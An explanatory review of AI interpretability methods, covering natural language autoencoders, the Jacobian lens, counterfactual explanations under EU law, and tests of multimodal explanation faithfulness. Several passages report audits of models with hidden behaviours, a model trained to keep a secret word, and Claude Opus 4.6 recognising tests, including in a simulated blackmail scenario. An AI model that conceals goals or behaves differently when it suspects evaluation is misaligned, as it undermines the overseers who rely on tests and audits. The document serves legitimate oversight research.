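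Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time when they had a natural language autoencoder. Without one, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. This is a clear improvement, but auditors with the autoencoder still failed in at least 85% of their attempts.

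When the auditor could search the documents about the fictitious study, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder's advantage also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but never the idea that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

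### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. One wrongly described the text before the rabbit couplet as including the words "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims about the input and compare each with the text. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims naming a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about details.

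The verbalizer's false claims were usually still related to the topic. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes rather than rely on single sentences.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training while reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to show whether a particular claim was true. All these figures are for claims about the input text, and nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model was doing with that text.

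Another disadvantage of oracles is that the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and asked one why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did. Its answer was a made-up theory about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also shift an oracle's score by ten points in either direction. A verbalizer receives no question, so its repeated mentions of Russian are better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Is the user Russian?"

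### Identifying a state or describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection: a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. In their example, one part of a description lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and the other describes the model as choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

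The deletion experiment supports this objection. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones did, as expected if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth.

The objection is right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that their training objective does not guarantee faithful descriptions. They rely on other evidence, which varies in strength. In the rabbit experiment, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this weakness. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a prompt stating that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers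 much more often.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may act like a new instruction in the prompt. In that case, the state would influence the choice but could represent the task rather than a belief. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

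The language case is better evidence that the descriptions are useful, because the faulty training examples existed independently of the autoencoder. In another case, Opus 4.6 received the wrong result, 492, from a rigged calculator but reported the correct one, 491. The descriptions and an attribution graph both suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand.

Independent checks are hardest to find for the uses that matter most to safety. Anthropic reports that descriptions of the model's internal states suggested it recognised a test in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the internal state represented artificial wording. The descriptions can also miss suspicions that the model states explicitly. In a simulated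 blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion, which was absent even from descriptions of neighbouring words.

Šekrst and Geld propose a check in which a researcher edits only the part of a description about what a state does, then reconstructs an activation from each version. If the two activations hardly differ, the score is no evidence for that part. If they do differ, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. This takes little work once there is a trained reconstructor, but it helps only when the description predicts observable behaviour.

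### Tests by outside researchers

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar autoencoder. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the 95.7% mainly as a sign that the autoencoder could turn activations into text and back, not that the descriptions were good.

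Another outside group used the small model Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the warm start matters. They trained one autoencoder on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

| Summaries used for the warm start | Final FVE | Claims about the text judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The almost equal scores strongly support the objection. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. With normal summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. In a more encouraging test, the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, and training removed it within 100 steps. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims, so these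 results may not apply fully to larger models.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer with scores from an independent one. It also evaluates each claim separately. An independent reconstructor provides a fairer test because it has had no chance to learn the verbalizer's quirks, but its scores still measure how well the state can be reconstructed, not what the state does.

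Autoencoders may be more useful for comparing two models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted a model's original activations from those of a version trained to keep a secret word. The descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the secret-keeping models tested. Finding the cause of an unexpected answer seems harder. In the experiments on surprising behaviour described earlier, three tools for reading activations did not help the predicting models.

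### What a model can put into words

Even an accurate verbalizer can only report what words can express, and a model may use much of its internal information without being able to name it. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ it computes

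J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

One method for translating a model's activations into words measures how a small change in the activation at a given layer affects the model's final layer, at the same position or later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The model's usual last step then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from the way the word is used in one particular prompt.

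In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote only the sentence.

The researchers then split the model's internal representation of a concept into a part built from at most 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and they replaced one part of that item's representation with the corresponding part of another item's. Replacing the first part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder, scaled to the same size. The model's report of a concept therefore depended mostly on a small part of its representation.

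The model also used information that was not in this form. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It appeared only when the model was asked for the part of speech. A self-explanation could therefore leave out something that affected the answer, even if the model reported everything available to it.

A separately trained verbalizer receives the whole activation, so it may be able to describe more than the model itself can report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some information will still be hard to translate, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour planted in a model. The Jacobian lens is more limited. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also lists words without showing how they are related, so "user"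 and "Russian" could mean that the user is Russian or that the user is asking about Russia.

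## Counterfactual explanations: how they are generated and tested

Someone denied a loan may care little about the model's internal states and want to know what would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation gives them a similar application that the model would approve. The solvers described earlier can attach a proof to such an example, but most methods only search for an example and check it by running the model.

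### The 2017 objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the formulation that most later methods start from. In their example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 would have received the loan if they had earned £45,000. They wanted such a statement to help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

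For an input x, their method looks for the changed input x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The squared gap between them penalises missing the target. The distance d(x, x′) penalises moving away from the real application, and λ sets how much the first penalty counts relative to the second. In practice, the program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. The search can use the same optimiser as training, but it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed.

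Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom income + 2 × savings is at least 90, with all amounts in thousands. Ivan earns 50 and has savings of 10, which gives him a score of 70. If d is the total change, the cheapest way to gain points is to save more, because each extra thousand counts double:

| λ | Extra savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.75 | 87.5 |
| 1 | 9.875 | 89.75 |
| 10 | 9.9875 | 89.975 |

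The score approaches 90 but never reaches it, so a lender using this objective would have to round up or aim slightly above the threshold.

The choice of distance matters more than the choice of optimiser. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. If five earlier applicants earned 20, 35, 50, 65 and 200, the median is 50, the distances from it are 30, 15, 0, 15 and 150, and the MAD is 15. The one very high income does not affect the MAD. If the MAD for savings is 5, saving 10 more is a distance of 10/5 = 2, while earning 20 more is a distance of only 20/15, or about 1.3. The recommended change switches from savings to income, although Ivan and the lender's rule are the same as before.

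Adding up the changes without squaring them also tends to leave most features unchanged. Wachter and colleagues showed this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answers included a race of 0.3, although race is coded only as 0 (white) or 1 (black). When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one answer required a grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, only the exam score changed, except for the two black students, whose race also had to change to white.

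That exception is evidence that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the outcome.

### What EU law now requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect. One of its recitals mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding, and they argued that the binding articles contained no such right. Companies also had trade secrets to protect, and a lay reader could not have followed a description of a neural network anyway. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it refers to facts about the applicant and leaves the model's workings out. (The black box stays closed only for the applicant. The lender's own search usually needs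 the model's derivatives.)

The EU's highest court has since found a right to an explanation in the binding text, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had denied a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Handing over a complex formula does not satisfy that right, and neither does a detailed description of every step, which would not be concise and intelligible.

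The CJEU wrote that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The judgment allows this format but does not require it. The explanation must also describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, and a single sentence saying that a higher income would have changed the result might not do that. The company had sent her information suggesting very good credit, while the actual profile treated her as not creditworthy. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected may see.

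The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender can't avoid it just by leaving the scoring to an agency. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the court decided in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the firm receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

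Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, it applies even when a person makes the final decision. An applicant may not be able to use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amendment postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for one large group of uses. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness checks in that group. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but the right may be hard to enforce before the classification rules apply because it depends on a system being high-risk.

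### Seven measures

Researchers score counterfactuals on several properties, illustrated here with the advice that Ivan should raise his savings to 20:

| Measure | What it asks | Ivan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the model give the desired decision on the changed input? | Yes, the score is exactly 90 |
| Proximity | How far is the changed input from the original? | 10 in total |
| Sparsity | How many features change? | One |
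| Realism | Does the changed input resemble real cases? | Only if some people who earn 50 have saved 20 |
| Diversity | How much do several counterfactuals for one decision differ? | Earning more would be a different option, saving 10.5 more would not |
| Actionability | Can the person make the change? | Perhaps, given time, whereas he could never change his age |
| Robustness to retraining | Does it still work after the lender updates the model? | No, if the threshold rises to 92 |

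Papers on counterfactuals usually call the fourth property plausibility, but "realism" avoids confusion with how convincing an explanation is.

Improving one property often makes another worse. The nearest counterfactual always lies on the edge of the region where the model approves, so a small change to the model can invalidate it. If Ivan saves 12 more instead of 10, his score is 94 and he still gets the loan after the threshold rises to 92, but he has to save 20% more than he needs to under the current model. The extra margin matters for someone who will spend a year following the advice, since lenders retrain their models in the meantime. The measures in the table don't determine how large a margin is fair.

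### From a changed input to an action

The best advice for Ivan depends on what the lender counts as a small change and what it assumes about his life:

| Assumption | Income | Savings | Total change | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total change | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Smallest straight-line distance | 54 | 18 | 12 | 8.9 |
| Savings cannot change | 70 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Savings are always 0.2 × income | 64.3 | 12.9 | 17.1 | 14.6 |

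The second row takes the shortest route to the line income + 2 × savings = 90. That route meets the line at a right angle, so savings rise twice as much as income. An extra thousand in income and two thousand in savings together add 1 + 4 = 5 points. Ivan is 20 points short, so he needs 4 thousand more in income and 8 thousand more in savings. He might find these two goals harder to follow than a single one, even though the distance is shorter.

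The last row treats the advice as an action with consequences. Recourse means actions that would get a person a different decision, and causal recourse works out their effects with a structural causal model. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues developed this approach around 2020, using a similar loan example. Suppose Ivan's savings depend on his income through the equation

savings = 0.2 × income + u

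where u stands for everything else that affects them. For Ivan, 10 = 0.2 × 50 + u, so u is 0. If his income rises by r, his savings rise by 0.2r, and his score rises by r + 2 × 0.2r = 1.4r. He needs 20 points, so r = 20/1.4, or about 14.3. The usual counterfactual with savings held fixed would have told him to find a raise of 20, which is 40% more than necessary.

Someone with the same income but savings of 12 has u = 2. The calculation keeps this extra 2 fixed, so the person is only 16 points short and needs a raise of 11.4.

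Side effects can also make advice too optimistic. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city, where savings fall by 0.2 for every extra 1 of income, a raise of r increases the score by only 0.6r, and Ivan needs a raise of 33.3. If he followed the fixed-savings advice and raised his income to 70, his savings would drop to 6, his score would be 82, and the lender would refuse him again.

Realism can't replace a causal model here. Suppose income and savings move together only because both depend on family wealth. An application with an income of 64.3 and savings of 12.9 would then be typical. But if Ivan got the raise, his savings would stay at 10, and his score would be 84.3. The raise would not make him the kind of applicant that the realistic counterfactual describes and the model approves.

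Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They pointed out that an accurate one is difficult to build and even harder to explain to a lay audience, and that counterfactuals can help people spot mistakes in their data. Leaving out causal models works well for finding such mistakes. If the lender has recorded Ivan's savings wrongly, correcting the figure won't change his income, so it is right to treat the features as independent. It works less well for advice about the future, where someone may change jobs because of a number calculated without accounting for what else the new job would change.

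### Several counterfactuals at once

Methods for tables often return a set of counterfactuals, because a person given only one may be unable to follow its advice. Wachter and colleagues started their search from several random points and kept the best answer, but they noted that the others could serve as a diverse set. DiCE, which Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published in 2020, searches for k counterfactuals together. Its objective has one term for reaching the desired decision, one for staying close to the original, and one for making the counterfactuals differ from each other.

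The spread is the determinant of a table whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance δ apart it comes to

diversity = 1 − 1/(1 + δ)²

Two identical options have a diversity score of 0. The distance between two of Ivan's options is the sum of their differences in income and savings, measured in tens of thousands. Savings of 20,000 at an income of 50,000 and savings of 19,000 at an income of 52,000 are 0.3 apart and score 0.41. Replacing the second option with savings of 10,000 at an income of 70,000 gives Ivan a real choice, and raises the distance to 3 and the diversity score to 0.94.

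DiCE lets the user hold features fixed or limit them to a range, which is a simple way to enforce actionability. After the search, it tries to restore changed features to their original values without changing the decision, so that the final counterfactuals change fewer features. But simple limits don't capture how features affect each other, and someone has to decide what each person can change.

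### Rewriting a text

An optimiser can raise a numeric feature such as savings by a tiny amount, but it can't move from "dull" to "lively" in tiny steps. Methods for text therefore propose whole edits and run the classifier on each. The simplest methods replace keywords, for example "terrible" with "great". This can produce clumsy sentences, so newer methods use a language model to rewrite the text.

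MiCE, which Alexis Ross and colleagues published in 2021, first trains a language model to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. To explain a decision, it blanks out the words that most influence the classifier, fills the gaps using the language model with the opposite label, and searches for the smallest share of words it can blank out and still change the decision. Polyjuice, which Tongshuang Wu and colleagues published the same year, lets the user choose the kind of edit with a code in the prompt, for example a negation, an insertion or a changed quantity, and mark where the edit should go. It produces fluent variations but doesn't target a particular classifier, so a separate step has to select the ones that change the decision.

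Distance is harder to define for text than for a loan application. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" reverses the meaning by changing one word, while a complete paraphrase keeps the meaning even though most of the words change. Researchers therefore report both the number of edits and the similarity in meaning, as measured by another model. Neither measure shows whether a smaller edit would have changed the prediction, because nobody can try every possible sentence.

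### Editing a photograph

Optimizing the 2017 objective directly over a photograph's pixels tends to produce an adversarial example, which differs from the original only by noise that people can't see. Such an image is valid and extremely close to the original, but it doesn't show which visible features mattered.

Diffusion models supply the missing constraint. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. To make a counterfactual, a program adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph and then lets the diffusion model clean it up, with an extra push at each step. Roughly,

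next image = denoised image − gradient of (a × classifier loss for the new label + b × distance from the original)

The first part of the gradient moves the image towards the new label, and the second keeps it close to the original photograph. Denoising keeps the image realistic, because a model trained on real photographs tends to remove patterns that don't occur in them, including most adversarial noise. The amount of noise added at the start determines how much the image can change. With too little noise, the program can't change a closed mouth to an open one, and with too much it produces a different person.

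A classifier's gradient is often close to noise, so following it may not produce a useful counterfactual. In 2022 Maximilian Augustin and colleagues combined this gradient with that of a second classifier, which they had trained to resist adversarial noise. This makes the images much clearer, but they then partly reflect what the second classifier responds to.

The diffusion model can also add unrequested changes. If older people in its training photographs often wear glasses, a request for an older face may produce glasses, whether or not they affect the classifier's output. To test whether they do, one can remove the glasses from the new image and run the classifier again. Without this test, a reader can't tell whether the classifier uses the glasses or the diffusion model added them only because of a pattern in its training data.

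### Language models and their own decision boundaries

A language model can write a counterfactual for its own decision without any search. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such counterfactuals are correct. They built three small datasets containing every combination of two to four features. In one, the model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, given one of 80 ages and one of 24 levels of education. They ran all 1,920 combinations through each of seven models, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked each model to alter an input so that its decision would change, and tested the altered input in a fresh conversation.

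When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models' answers on the income data were valid 97.14% of the time on average. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, validity fell to 36.30%.

The high figure is less impressive because the models usually made far larger changes than necessary. The researchers measured the size of each change with Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages the fractions. A distance of 1 means that every feature changes by its full range. OpenAI's o3 always gave valid answers, but overshot the nearest valid input by 0.16 on the income data, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of floors,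 bedrooms and bathrooms. That answer is correct, but of little use to someone who wants to know the smallest change that would be enough.

When asked for a minimal change, the models usually made edits too small to change the prediction. The few edits that worked were very close to the decision boundary, with excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. On average, the models found a nearest valid input in 14.9% of cases, compared with 2.89% when they were not asked for a minimal change. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

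Mayne and colleagues checked whether the invalid answers had a simple cause. Inconsistent decisions did not explain them, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid answers remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Weak arithmetic may have held back some models, but o3 picked the closest of four candidates correctly in all 1,000 trials and still failed the main task. In 30 samples of written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances but never tried to predict its own decision, and it referred to the classifier as if it were a separate program. A six-step plan that told it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

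A newer study gives a more favourable picture. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to make minimal edits to film reviews, and to short texts from which a given statement did or did not follow. These are the shares of edits that changed the model's own decision for six of the models, with the plainest of three prompts:

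| Model | Film reviews | Does the statement follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 22% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80% | 65% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Each doubling of model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, had found no clear link between general ability and success.

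The type of task probably explains much of the difference. Two closely related Llama models with 70 billion parameters succeeded on 82% of film reviews in one study and only 15% of house prices in the other, although both prompts asked for minimal edits. A model can change the verdict on a film by replacing negative words with positive ones, and most readers would agree on the result, but to move a house just past $1.5 million, it has to locate its own invisible threshold. The 2026 study also couldn't establish whether a smaller edit would have worked. With the plain prompt, the largest Qwen model's edits amounted to about 22% of the length of a review. If changing 5% would have been enough, these counterfactuals overshoot too, and the two studies' findings are more alike than their headline figures.

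Kalyvas and colleagues also compared the edits with passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. For the largest models, half to three fifths of the edits fell inside those passages. A prompt that had the model list the decisive words before editing them usually brought the edits closer to the human markings. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this prompt made the explanations less faithful, but it raised the share of successful edits in 11 of 20 settings compared with the plain prompt. It lowered that share for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, so a prompt that brings a large model's explanations closer to human markings can also make them slightly less faithful to the model.

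A successful edit may also reveal a mistake. In the paper's sample exchange, the model wrongly answers that "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. Changing "animal" to "cat" changes the answer to no, so the edit is a valid counterfactual even though the original answer was wrong.

For now, a user should treat a language model's counterfactual as a guess and run the model on it. This takes one more query and catches every invalid answer. Detecting overshooting also requires trying smaller changes.

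### What the measures leave out

A counterfactual can score well on all seven measures without its reader learning anything from it. Wachter and colleagues expected people to understand counterfactuals easily when only a few variables change, and compared them to warnings doctors already give, such as that people with a body mass index above 40 have a greater risk of ill health. Their guess is reasonable, but only a test with readers could confirm it. Asking readers if they are satisfied would not be enough, since GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

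Both studies of language models scored the counterfactuals automatically, and Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may not capture whether people can understand or use an explanation. In their comparison with human markings, a high overlap means that the model edited words people consider important, but someone who reads the edit may still be unable to predict the model's next decision.

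The advice that Ivan raise his savings to 20 is valid, changes one feature and requires the smallest total change. But if he learns only that 20 would have been enough, he doesn't know whether 18 would have been enough too. Even if the lender adds that no smaller change would work, he can't tell that savings of 18 would be enough with an income of 54. A yes/no feature, such as Ana's missing guarantor, leaves less doubt because it has only one alternative. The automatic measures don't score an explanation higher for using this clearer kind of feature.

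### Too many answers, and impossible ones

Even an honest lender has to choose among counterfactuals. In the law-school data, the counterfactual found with the weighted distance raised one student's exam score from 18.3 to 34.9 and left the grades unchanged. The one found with the plain distance raised the score only to 20.6 but also required a grade average of 8.4. Both are correct for the same network, but a grade average of 8.4 is impossible. Wachter and colleagues fixed a similar problem in a diabetes dataset by keeping each value within the range seen in training. That limit would rule out the 8.4 average, but it would still allow combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, if each number is within range.

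Counterfactual explanations of the same decision can also conflict. A model with an irregular decision boundary might reject Ivan at his current income of 50 but approve him at 47 or 70. One explanation would then be that he needs to earn less, and another that he needs to earn more. Someone checking the model should see both, because the conflict suggests a fault. Ivan probably needs only the second, plus a warning about the first if he plans to contest the decision.

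As with abductive explanations, a lender that can choose which counterfactual to show can hide the role of a sensitive feature. If a model would approve an applicant either with a different race or with a much higher income, the lender can show only the income counterfactual. That explanation would be true, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several diverse counterfactuals, which makes hiding the feature harder, but an applicant still can't know what is missing from the list. They also expect the best tools for finding systematic bias to be statistics on many decisions rather than explanations of single ones.

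Longer lists of counterfactuals reveal more of the lender's model. Suppose Ivan learns that he would just qualify with savings of 20 at his present income, or with an income of 70 and his present savings. If he guesses correctly that the rule is a weighted sum, he can work out the entire rule from these two counterfactuals, because only one line passes through both points, income + 2 × savings = 90. He would need far more counterfactuals for a model with hundreds of features, but each honest answer near the boundary still reveals a little of what the lender may regard as a trade secret.

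## Explanations that combine images and text

A multimodal explanation combines images and text, usually as a sentence with a marked region of the image. An altered photograph can show what would change a classifier's decision, but viewers have to work out which alteration mattered unless a sentence names it. Researchers also use the term for text about a decision based on several kinds of input, called modalities, such as a brain scan and a memory test.

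### Sentences and regions that people would choose

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-X, a dataset of 41,817 explanations for answers to questions about photographs. Annotators saw a photograph, a question and its answer. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), a short early report on the project, they then wrote the text that should follow the word "because". For some photographs, annotators also outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

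Park and colleagues trained a system that works in three steps:

1. An answering network reads the photograph and the question and picks an answer.
2. A second network takes the photograph, question and answer and gives a weight to each cell of a 14 × 14 grid. The cells with high weights are the marked region.
3. A text generator uses the weighted image, the question and the answer to write a sentence.

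When asked whether a meal was healthy, the system answered no, mentioned a hot dog and toppings, and highlighted the hot dog. The outlines were used only for testing, so the system learned what to highlight only because this helped it imitate the human sentences.

Park and colleagues scored each sentence by its similarity to the human ones, and each region by its similarity to the human outlines. Neither score measures how the system reached its answer. The answering network uses its own weights over the grid to choose the answer. On VQA-X, these weights had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the human outlines, compared with 0.34 for the region in the explanation. They treat the higher figure as an improvement, and it does make the explanation more plausible, but the weights that helped produce the answer had the lower correlation.

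In 2021 Maxime Kayser and colleagues combined VQA-X with two other datasets in a benchmark called e-ViL. Human raters judged whether an explanation justified the answer, so e-ViL also measures plausibility.

In one test of usefulness, Park and colleagues showed people the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, and asked them to guess whether the system had answered correctly. People were right 57.5% of the time without an explanation, 61.5% with sentences from a version of the system that couldn't point to part of the image, and 70.0% with both a sentence and a region. However, the explanations may have helped simply by revealing the system's hidden answer. If a sentence justifies "vacuuming" and the correct answer is something else, the system must have been wrong.

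### Altering what the explanation cites

Current vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, can explain their own answers. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, check such an explanation by changing the thing it cites:

1. The model answers a question about an image and then explains its answer.
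2. A separate language model picks out the visual concept that the explanation treats as decisive and writes an instruction for altering it.
3. An image editor follows the instruction and tries to leave everything else unchanged.
4. The first model answers and explains again, and the separate language model judges the result.

The judge gives one point if the new answer fits the edit and another if the new explanation reflects it. The score for a concept is the product of the two, so it is 1 only if both points are given. For example, a model identified a cat as a domestic shorthair from its coat. After the editor gave the cat a Siamese coat, the model answered "Siam" and cited the new markings, so the score was 1.

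Ding and colleagues selected 120 questions from OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge, and ran the test with one edit per question.

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation reflects the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral, 12 billion | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3, 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
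| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Gemini's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that picks the concepts and judges the results. That drop is about as large as Gemini's lead over the next-best model, so the lead is less secure than it looks.

A faulty image edit can make the judge's score too high or too low. In one case, the model identified rugby from the oval ball, and the edit instruction was to replace it with a round soccer ball. The model still answered rugby and described an oval ball, so it scored 0. The judge couldn't determine whether the model had failed to detect the new ball or the editor had never produced one, because its prompt includes the answers, the explanations and the edit instruction, but not the edited image. If one edit in ten failed in this way, even a perfectly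 faithful model could score no more than 0.9.

An edit that changes too much can make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose an explanation cites the cars in an image of a 1950s street, and an editor asked to modernise the cars also modernises the shop signs. The signs might then change the model's answer, and the change would be wrongly counted as evidence for the explanation.

Using a different editor changed the average score by at most 0.03. This is mildly reassuring, but two editors can fail on the same pictures. Ding and colleagues suggest confining edits to a marked area and measuring how much the whole image has changed. Another simple check would be to use a separate vision model to test whether the ball is now round.

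Even a perfect edit may not test the reason the model gave. Any model that can recognise a Siamese cat will change its answer when shown one, whether or not the coat decided its first answer. Hiding the coat would be a better test. An edit can also make a real reason look false. If the ball is removed from a rugby picture, the players' kit and the goalposts may be enough for the model to give the same answer. The ball could still have been one of its reasons, just as Ben's guarantor supported an approval that Ben would have received anyway.

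### Tying the text to a classifier's internal state

Many classifiers of images and text can't write explanations. *CAuSE* adds a separate explainer to such a classifier, for example one that labels memes as offensive or not. The classifier converts the picture and text into a list of numbers, its internal state, and its final part, the head, converts that state into a label. The explainer is the small language model GPT-2, which receives the internal state in place of its first word and learns to write explanations from samples. People wrote the samples for two of the three datasets. GPT-4o wrote those for the third, the meme dataset, and the researchers checked them.

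Training also checks whether the explainer's output preserves the classifier's state. A small network converts the explainer's word scores back into a state, and a copy of the classifier's head predicts a label from it. The copy has to predict the same label as the original. The training program also performs interchange interventions, copying a random fifth of the neuron values from one example's run into another's in both heads. The copy's prediction should then change in the same way as the original's.

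These swaps happen after the explainer has produced its words. They make the copied head behave like the original, which encourages the explainer to preserve the state. They don't test whether the reason after "because" is true.

The paper's metric, CCMR, has a similar limit. It changes the internal state until the classifier gives a different label, and then checks whether the explainer's text names the new label. A composite score combines this with how often the text names any label at all, using the harmonic mean:

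composite = 2ab / (a + b)

For one meme classifier, an explainer trained only to imitate the sample explanations had a CCMR of 83% but named a label in only 10% of cases, so its composite score was 18%. CAuSE had a CCMR of 55% and named a label in 50% of cases, for a composite score of 53%. CAuSE had the best composite score in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, although its scores ranged from 25% to 81%.

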